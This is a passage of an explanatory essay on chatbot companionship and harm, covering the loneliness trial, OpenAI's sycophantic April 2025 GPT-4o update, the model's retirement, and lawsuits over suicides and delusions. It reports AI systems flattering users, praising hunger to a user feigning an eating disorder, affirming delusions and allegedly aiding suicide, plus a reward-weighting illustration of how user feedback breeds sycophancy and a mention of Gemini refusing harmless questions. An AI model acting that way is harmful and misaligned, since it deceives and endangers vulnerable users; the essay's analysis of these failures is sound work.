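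The heaviest user was about 8.3 standard deviations above the average (22.33 minutes divided by 2.7). Once the analysis includes personal traits, the coefficient for loneliness is 0.01 per standard deviation, so the predicted difference is 0.08 points on the scale from 1 to 4. Over the eight questions, that adds up to about two-thirds of a point, less than changing one answer from "rarely" to "sometimes" would add. Reading the coefficient as a figure per minute would wrongly give 0.22 points. Because 0.01 is rounded, the predicted difference could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.12 points.

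Even this small estimate relies on extrapolation. Almost everybody in the trial was within a few minutes of the average, so the slope mostly reflects the difference between, say, four minutes and eight. Extending it in a straight line to 28 minutes is a guess. The other effects were small too. Ophir and colleagues single out the largest of those involving the kind of conversation, a coefficient of 0.05 for how non-personal topics altered the link between time and socializing. They equate it with a correlation of about 0.05, which accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation between people.

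A minority could still have serious problems despite these small averages, but the experiment included hardly anyone who used ChatGPT as a companion the way Ayrin used Leo. The heaviest user spent about 13 hours with the chatbot over the 28 days, less than Ayrin spent in a typical week.

### Headlines about lonely users

Three days after the paper came out, Fortune published an article by Nolan (2025), *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*. The public radio programme Marketplace interviewed the paper's first author, MIT doctoral student Cathy Fang, under the title *Study finds extensive AI chatbot use can deepen feelings of loneliness*. Both titles present a correlation as a possible effect. Engadget used a more careful title, *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT use*, and noted in the article that the trial had no control group.

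In Bloomberg's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use would necessarily have negative consequences, because they had not controlled how long people used the chatbot and had no group that went without it. The joint statement by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI described the link with extended use as a correlation and advised against generalizing the results.

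The journalists had some excuse, however, because the discussion in the March paper opened by saying that long daily interactions with chatbots "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes", a causal claim. The joint statement also reported that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence", one of the findings that the revision dropped. By the summer of 2026 Fortune was again reporting that chatbots might leave people lonelier, in Osmonbekov (2026), *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, an article about a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults.

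Fang told AI Frontiers, in *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, that she would like to do a follow-up that focuses more closely on people who already have severe loneliness or depression. She also suggested that future studies include a group without AI. Such a trial could test whether ChatGPT is most likely to hurt the people who are most likely to seek comfort from it.

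## How GPT-4o became too flattering and was withdrawn

Everyone in the four-week experiment talked to GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. About a month after the results came out, OpenAI updated the model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company reversed the update within days. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o altogether in August 2025 and discovered that some customers had become very attached to it.

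### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive. Users complained that the model praised nearly everything they wrote. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with aphorisms praising hunger.

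By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

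By then OpenAI was training its models on several reward signals, such as whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI acknowledged that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

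A small extra signal can have a large effect. Suppose the combined score of a reply is

$$R = r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $r_{\text{main}}$ is the primary signal, $r_{\text{thumbs}}$ is the signal from the buttons and $w$ is its weight. Say the primary signal puts a candid reply 0.2 points ahead of a flattering one, while the buttons put the flattering one 0.5 points ahead. If $w$ is 0, the candid reply wins by 0.2 points. If $w$ is 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.05. If both replies start out equally likely and the price of drift, $\beta$, is 0.1, the optimal model's share of flattering replies rises from 12% to 62%. These values are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.

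The buttons were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company had seen stored memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated each change's effect.

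### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the new version in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance, and the results were generally good. None of the evaluations it used to approve a release specifically tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one. Those given the new version seemed to like it.

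The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It compared the two versions partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new model had been trained to earn good ratings, so a flattering model would probably pass. The test also measured usage patterns, but people may well use a chatbot more because it flatters them.

The best warning came from expert testers on staff who spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were not specifically checking for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

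The company was also researching emotional reliance, which it had named as a risk in GPT-4o's system card eight months earlier, but it had not made this research part of its release process. After the rollback, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, to block releases over personality problems even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The last change should help with flattery that users tire of, as Ayrin did with Leo's, but less with flattery they keep enjoying.

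OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year before. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on a Reddit forum, found talk of therapy and emotional attachment as early as March 2023 and a steep rise after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. But OpenAI can't have been entirely surprised, since it had prepared for romantic advances before that release.

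### Removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users and removed GPT-4o for most of them. It presented the new model as an improvement in manner as well as ability, calling it "less effusively agreeable" (Dataconomy, 2025). Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

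Many users protested GPT-4o's removal on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within a day Sam Altman relented. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch usage while deciding how long to offer older models. On 12 August the model returned to the menu for all paying customers, but not for people on the free plan. According to VentureBeat, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

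OpenAI had also planned to retire its older voice mode, the kind Lilian Weng and Lisa Li had talked to, within 30 days of GPT-5's launch. On 9 September it postponed this too, explaining that the voice was "special to some folks".

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post and applied any of ten labels that fitted. They found that 33.0% of the posts described GPT-4o as more than a tool, 22.5% treated it as a companion, and 7.4% described it as a relief from loneliness. The paper's text gives 27% for relational attachment as a whole, which must exclude the "more than a tool" label, since that label alone covers more posts.

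Lai also reports that about 13% of posts showed "instrumental dependency", meaning reliance on the model as a working tool. Most of these posts were labelled for feeling valued, confident or understood, which sounds closer to companionship than to work. Only 3.7% of all posts were labelled for productivity.

These percentages describe posts by protesters, and ChatGPT's users in general may have felt differently. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. People who were indifferent to GPT-4o's removal had little reason to use the hashtag, and some who did use it may have exaggerated their grief for an audience. The percentages also depend heavily on which posts are chosen and how they are labeled. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of 150 posts from the same period, found emotional attachment in 38% of the English posts and 78% of the Japanese ones.

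### The case for keeping GPT-4o

The protesters' first argument was about continuity. Some had named their chatbot and felt that its identity depended on the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Users evidently felt that they had the same companion through most of those changes, but they did not feel this about GPT-5.

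They also objected to the lack of warning. One user wished for "a chance to say goodbye" to a chatbot called Hugh, and another, a creative business owner, called the sudden loss a huge blow. A few weeks' notice would have cost OpenAI little compared with running the model indefinitely, and it would have helped people who used GPT-4o for work as much as those who loved it.

The third complaint was paternalism. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote, and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who pulls a child's plate away. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grief into a campaign about rights. Of 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 also used the language of rights or consent, compared with about 15% of posts with milder wording or none. The difference is suggestive, but the sample is very small, and the word list missed nearly nine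 in ten of the posts in which the researchers themselves saw a loss of choice.

The argument about choice grew stronger in September, when OpenAI confirmed that, for safety reasons, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked. Someone who paid to keep GPT-4o as a confidant might therefore get answers from a different model at the moments that mattered most to them.

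Wu followed the hashtag for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted them. About 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count under up to two headings:

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
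| Its manner and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared working history | 11% |

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a replacement rather than a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. The two are hard to separate, because much of what users value in a companion is its manner. Evaluators with no evident stake in the dispute were also divided. When Surge AI, which supplies data for training AI models, had them compare the two models, they preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%. The company described GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional".

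### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back the previous August because some subscribers needed time to adapt and preferred its warmth. It had since made newer models warmer and given users more control over their tone. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

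The 0.1% would be 800,000 of the 800 million weekly users that Altman had reported in October, or fewer if OpenAI was counting only those active on a given day. Only paying customers could select GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a menu. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. The figure supports OpenAI's claim that most people had moved on, but it shows little about how much the rest would lose. Some of them probably kept the model for creative writing or out of habit.

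OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in the notice, although lawsuits over users' deaths had by then named GPT-4o. Elsewhere, according to Wu, it had said that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Safety is the most serious objection to the protesters' case, because the warmth they wanted to keep may have been hard to separate from behaviour that harmed some people. OpenAI's handling did not help win them over. In November a member of its technical staff, who posts as roon, had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

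Users had 15 days to prepare, which is hardly "plenty of notice". The following May, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before withdrawing GPT-4.5 and 90 before withdrawing o3. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were in revolt again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Posts with the hashtag peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not change its mind.

Few protesters discussed moving elsewhere, and alternatives were the main subject of only about 2% of the posts that Wu could classify. Lai attributes the lack of such talk in August to people seeing their companions as beings that existed only in GPT-4o. Users could copy their instructions and old conversations to another chatbot, but OpenAI owned the model and did not release its weights. Programmers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects OpenAI's models to other software. But on 17 February OpenAI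 removed the version it had updated to match ChatGPT's, and the latest fixed version it still offered dated from November 2024.

Replika's owner upset its users in 2023 by deliberately changing how its companions behaved. OpenAI ended these relationships by replacing an old model with a new one, which software companies do all the time. It had never sold GPT-4o as a companion, and most customers could treat the change as an upgrade, but others grieved. Their distress also had some influence on the company, as Kirk and colleagues had warned it might. GPT-4o stayed available for six months after OpenAI first tried to remove it.

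Lai proposes that developers plan for such endings by offering archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Archives seem easy to defend, but continued access is harder because it would let the people most attached to an old model keep using it, even though its developer considers it less safe.

### Warmer and cooler models since

OpenAI began adjusting GPT-5's manner eight days after its launch and has continued to alter the tone of later models. Its release notes describe the main changes up to spring 2026:

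| Date | Model or setting | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer, with small remarks such as "Good question" |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | More conversational, with new styles such as Friendly and Candid |
| 19 December 2025 | Personalization settings | Users can turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational by default |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More "measured and grounded in tone" |
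| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less declarative phrasing |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |

The change of 10 February, three days before GPT-4o's last day, seems to have made the default less warm. These descriptions come from OpenAI, which published them without scores for warmth, so it is hard to tell how large each change was. In March Altman called GPT-5.4 his "favorite model to talk to", according to TechRadar.

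OpenAI has tried to add warmth without bringing back flattery, and said that the August 2025 change had not increased sycophancy in its internal tests. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a paper by Oxford researchers, gives reason to doubt that the two can easily be separated. The researchers trained five language models to sound warmer. The warm versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false belief, so a model that did this 10 times in 100 would do it about 14 times. The effect was greatest when the user's message expressed sadness. Models trained to be colder were at least as accurate as the originals.

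OpenAI's changes may have been gentler than the ones in that experiment, so its results might not apply to them. But the typical companion user is sad and looking for comfort. In a similar warning about GPT-5.1, Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) said a warmer ChatGPT could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people.

In May 2026 OpenAI made its default model, by then GPT-5.5 Instant, more personal and reduced its use of emoji, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported. OpenAI updated the model later that month to make it more natural in everyday conversation. OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October 2026, and its announcement covered interactive diagrams, calculators and faster answers but did not mention warmth.

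## Deaths, delusions and the lawsuits since October 2024

On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February, aged 14. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that it was the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). The case shifted public attention from unusual romances with chatbots to the harm chatbots could cause.

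Newspapers had linked an earlier death to a chatbot. In early 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties, who was extremely anxious about climate change, died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a character called Eliza on the app Chai. His widow showed the chat logs to journalists, who reported that the chatbot had encouraged his belief that he could give his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was working on safety, including adding helpful text under conversations that became dangerous.

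### What Garcia alleged

Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. His mother alleged that his mental health declined severely soon afterwards. He became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia told senators that the chatbot presented itself as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist, and engaged in sexual role-play with him. She said it never told him to talk to a human being when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that the app had no way to alert an adult. In their last exchange, the chatbot urged him to "come home".

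The dispute over design centres on that phrase. A program that continues a love story would plausibly welcome a lover's offer to come home, whereas a person who had read the boy's earlier messages would probably have understood the offer differently. Garcia argued that a company selling such a program to teenagers should have prepared for this.

Her lawyers saw his final messages, but she did not, because the company claimed them as trade secrets. Outsiders who want to know what a chatbot contributed to a death have the same problem because the developer usually controls the best evidence.

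### Product or speech?

Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, lists wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability among the claims. Garcia argued that the app's design was unsafe for minors and that the company had failed to warn parents. According to National Law Review, product liability generally requires a defective and unreasonably dangerous product that causes physical harm. Strict liability would help Garcia because she would not have to prove that the company was careless.

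The company asked the court to dismiss the case. As The Dispatch notes, a judge ruling on such a request assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the plaintiff could then win. Judge Anne Conway's order of 21 May 2025 therefore contains no finding about why Sewell died.

Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check is easy to classify as a defect in the app. A chatbot's declaration of love is harder to classify, because the words are an expression but the developer's training and instructions made them likely.

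The company also argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway accepted that it could defend its users' rights. But she wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", as Legal Newsline reported. She declined to decide the question at that stage, although people sometimes cite this as a ruling that chatbot output has no protection.

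The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, called her analysis cursory. FIRE points out on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Parents who blamed a film or a video game for a death have usually lost. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot that writes privately to one child and adapts to his replies, but those differences don't obviously stop its output from being speech.

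Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had supplied technology and computing services that Character.AI could not have done without. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, disputed the court's jurisdiction over them, and she allowed them to do so again once there was more evidence.

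### Settlement, bankruptcy and auction

Other families also sued Character.AI, accusing it of exposing children to sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent. The settlement ended Garcia's case before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or had caused her son's death, and it left the free-speech question open.

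Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The lawsuits evidently contributed, but it is hard to say how much. Both founders had gone back to Google, the previous chief executive had left for Disney in September, and the company was competing with ChatGPT and Gemini.

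A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with unsettled claims then have to compete with its other creditors for the money from the sale. At the auction, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the Character.AI platform with a bid of just over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Together the bids come to about a twentieth of the $1 billion at which investors valued Character.AI in 2023.

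The platform's assets include years of intimate conversations. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the 48-page draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for handling users' data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company said that adults' accounts and chat histories would pass to the buyer with the platform, but under-18s' accounts and data would not. The court still has to approve the sale, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

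### Raine v. OpenAI

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide that April. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by November he was confiding in it about suicidal thoughts. Garcia's earlier case concerned Character.AI, which sold characters for role-play, and OpenAI could regard that as a different kind of product from ChatGPT.

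The Raines based their complaint on their son's chat logs. They alleged that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, had given him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt and offered to help with a suicide note. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had repeatedly flagged his messages and no one had acted, and that the company had weakened its safeguards and cut short its safety testing before releasing the model. They argued that ChatGPT's human-like language and apparent empathy made their son rely on it and drew him away from his family.

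OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death devastating and denying responsibility. The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had got past its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as saying he was inventing a character. It also said he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, had looked for information elsewhere, and had told the chatbot that people he turned to for help ignored him. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

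Much of both accounts could be true. A transcript that runs for months can contain 100 referrals to a crisis line and also some replies that did harm. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but they also made him especially vulnerable to a bad reply. In California a defendant's conduct can count as a cause of harm without being the only one, so his history would not automatically decide the case, which is still open.

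When the suit became public, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can deteriorate over long conversations, which are the kind companion users have.

### Further suits by families and states

In November 2025 Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had both represented Garcia, brought seven more cases against OpenAI. Four concerned the suicides of people aged 17 to 48, and three concerned people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that it was reviewing the filings and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

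More suits followed in 2026. In January a mother sued over the death of her 40-year-old son, who had long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT. A Canadian mother sued in California in June over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder claimed the chatbot had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In a similar claim about Google's Gemini, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died in October 2025 at 36, alleges that the assistant convinced his son that he was on a secret mission to free his sentient AI wife.

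The largest group of complaints arrived within two days in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13: eight by state attorneys general, four by individuals or families, and a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced one of the four, which concerns a 15-year-old boy. Its lawyers had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts, which have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding. The lawyers expect the new complaints to join it.

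Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman in June. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had earlier begun investigating how a man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University used ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix describe Florida's concerns as similar to those of the eight other states, so nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising safety its product did not have, particularly to parents. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and create dependence. The complaints extend well beyond companionship to medical and tax advice, data collection and autonomous agents that misbehave.

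The states' cases could succeed or fail for different reasons than the families'. A family has to connect ChatGPT to one person's death, so OpenAI can point to that person's history in its defense, as it did with Adam Raine. A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers can rely mainly on what the company promised and knew. ChatGPT could therefore be unsafe even if a family lost, and a state could win without proving that it caused any particular death.

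### From a hypothesis to case reports

In November 2023, before the lawsuits about delusions, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. It is one symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. Østergaard reasoned that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person although the user knows that it isn't, and that this tension might feed delusions. Hardly anyone understands how the software works, which also leaves plenty of room for suspicion.

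He had no cases to report at the time. By August 2025 he had received many emails from users, relatives and journalists, most describing delusions linked to chatbot use. He wrote that his hypothesis was probably right and called for systematic research. The same year, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported treating 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms tied to long chatbot use. Most were young adults with underlying vulnerabilities.

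Sakata's colleagues at the university described one case in more detail. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors found reassurances such as "You're not crazy" in the chat logs. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. She relapsed three months later, after she had stopped the medication and gone back to long chatbot sessions.

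Her symptoms went away and returned with her use of the chatbot, which would be strong evidence that it caused them if nothing else had changed. But before the first episode she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, which can themselves bring on psychosis, and she had restarted the stimulants before the relapse. The logs show that the chatbot encouraged her belief, but not whether she would have become ill without it.

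Harm linked to a chatbot can come from bad information rather than companionship or flattery. Another report from 2025 describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He was admitted to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning.

Journalists and support groups have collected more cases than doctors have. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental-health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group founded in 2025, has attracted people in 22 countries, and more than six in ten of its members had never been mentally ill before. If that is accurate, people without a diagnosis are also at risk. However, people who join a support group are not a random sample of everyone affected, and a first episode of psychosis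 by definition happens to someone who has not had one before.

### How agreement could strengthen a false belief

Most researchers propose sycophancy, repeated over a long conversation, as the mechanism. Dohnány and colleagues called it a "technological folie à deux" in a 2025 paper, after the old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. The user expresses a suspicion and the chatbot responds as if it were plausible, which encourages the user to put it more strongly. The chatbot then continues a text that contains both the stronger version and its own earlier agreement, which makes further agreement likely.

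A little probability theory helps to show why this can persuade somebody who is reasoning fairly normally. When a person hears agreement, the odds that they give to a belief should change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement if the belief is true})}{P(\text{agreement if the belief is false})}$$

If a friend agrees more readily with true beliefs than with false ones, their agreement is some evidence that a belief is true. Agreement from a chatbot that would agree either way is no evidence, but a user may treat it like the friend's. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance that his neighbours are watching him, and he takes each sympathetic reply from such a chatbot as weak evidence, 1.2 times as likely if they are watching him as if they are not. One reply raises his estimate to about 6%, and 20 replies raise it to about 67%, although he has learned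 nothing about his neighbours.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much a real user's belief moves with each reply, and delusions probably involve more than faulty updating. Still, it explains why length matters, and why a model that agrees slightly too often could do harm over a month. It also suggests that people who talk mostly to the chatbot are most exposed, because they are less likely to have a friend who tells them the neighbours are just putting the bins out.

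The Oxford experiment with warmer models supports the part of this account about the chatbot. The evidence for the part about the human is mainly chat logs from people who became ill.

### How chatbots answer people in crisis

Researchers can write the user's messages themselves to test a chatbot's replies without putting anyone at risk. In a 2025 study, McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question could be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered questions in the most dangerous group and always directly answered those in the safest, but they were much less consistent in between. On questions one step below the most dangerous, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

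Gemini also tended to refuse harmless questions, such as requests for statistics, so its low figure is not simply a better result. A person who gets a refusal may stop asking for help. Each question in this test also stood alone, so the results are weak evidence of how chatbots behave in long conversations, where OpenAI admits its safeguards weaken.

*The Psychogenic Machine*, another 2025 study, came closer to those conditions. It tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each, in which a simulated user gradually becomes delusional, believing, for example, that the AI loves him or that he has a divine mission. The models offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help, in only about a third of the replies where one was called for. In 51 of the 128 conversations, they never offered one. They did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion or the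 harmful plan, as presumably happens in many real conversations.

OpenAI reported better results in October 2025 from its own test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these cases because they were hard, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The company also defined what counted as a good answer, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when judging replies, so experts may disagree about some of the remaining failures.

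Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests. The results are most useful for judging the products people in the lawsuits used, and for showing that performance varies a lot between models and can improve within months.

### Why there is no rate of harm

This evidence doesn't show how often chatbots cause deaths or delusions, because lawsuits and case reports begin with someone who has come to harm. They leave out everyone who had similar conversations and was fine, and anyone whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend. Lawsuits also leave out people like the 30 Replika users, surveyed by Maples and colleagues, who credited the app with stopping a suicide attempt.

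With so many users, some suicides will inevitably follow chatbot conversations by coincidence. Around 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 had died at that rate, there would have been about 72,000 suicides among them in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of these people would have talked to it in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. A 1% increase in risk from ChatGPT would mean about 720 more deaths a year, and a 1% decrease about 720 fewer, but nobody could detect either change by reading transcripts. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress can't show whether the chatbot affects the risk, since they include people in difficulty whatever the cause.

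To find a rate, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, and record everyone's mental health before they start. Suppose 30 in 100,000 people develop psychosis in a year and heavy chatbot use doubles that. A study would need to follow roughly 70,000 heavy users and as many non-users for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT had 981 participants.

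Searching hospital records is a cheaper way to start. Østergaard and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found a few dozen whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by feeding delusions. That is fewer than one patient in a thousand, but it is probably an undercount, because the notes mention chatbots only if somebody brought them up. Researchers could instead ask people with a first episode of psychosis about their chatbot use in the months before, and ask matched people without psychosis the same questions. Developers are in the best position to investigate because they have the chat logs. OpenAI, for example, could have checked whether signs of delusion in its logs rose after it released an overly flattering update in April 2025 and fell after it withdrew the update days later.

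Timing matters because, as with loneliness, the illness could cause the heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. A person entering a manic episode sleeps little, has grand ideas and wants to talk about them at hours when only the chatbot is available. Heavy use would then be an early symptom, and relatives who later found the logs could easily mistake it for the cause.

Sceptical psychiatrists add that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis and is a poor name. Most published cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that usually accompany psychosis, and some involve people who were intensely preoccupied but perhaps not ill. Sceptics also point out that delusions have always drawn on the technology of the day, and that when patients believed the radio was sending them messages, people did not conclude that radio caused schizophrenia.

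The comparison with radio is a good reason not to assume that AI caused every delusion about it. The comparison fails in one respect, because a radio couldn't reply to a patient who thought a broadcast was about him, whereas the chatbot told the woman who believed she had reached her brother that she wasn't crazy.

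## Safeguards that developers added

On 4 August 2025, three weeks before Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long conversations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* (2025). Over the following year, OpenAI retrained its models to answer distressed people differently, began passing sensitive conversations to another model, and gave parents some control over teenagers' accounts. There is fairly good evidence that the retraining changed what ChatGPT writes, but much less about the other measures or about whether any of these changes makes users less dependent.

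### Teaching the model to answer differently

OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, on 3 October 2025. Its staff had written detailed guides to good and bad replies for people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment. OpenAI reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's replies or advising on policy. A guide gives raters a reason to mark down a comforting reply that encourages someone to give up on their friends, which their preference alone would not.

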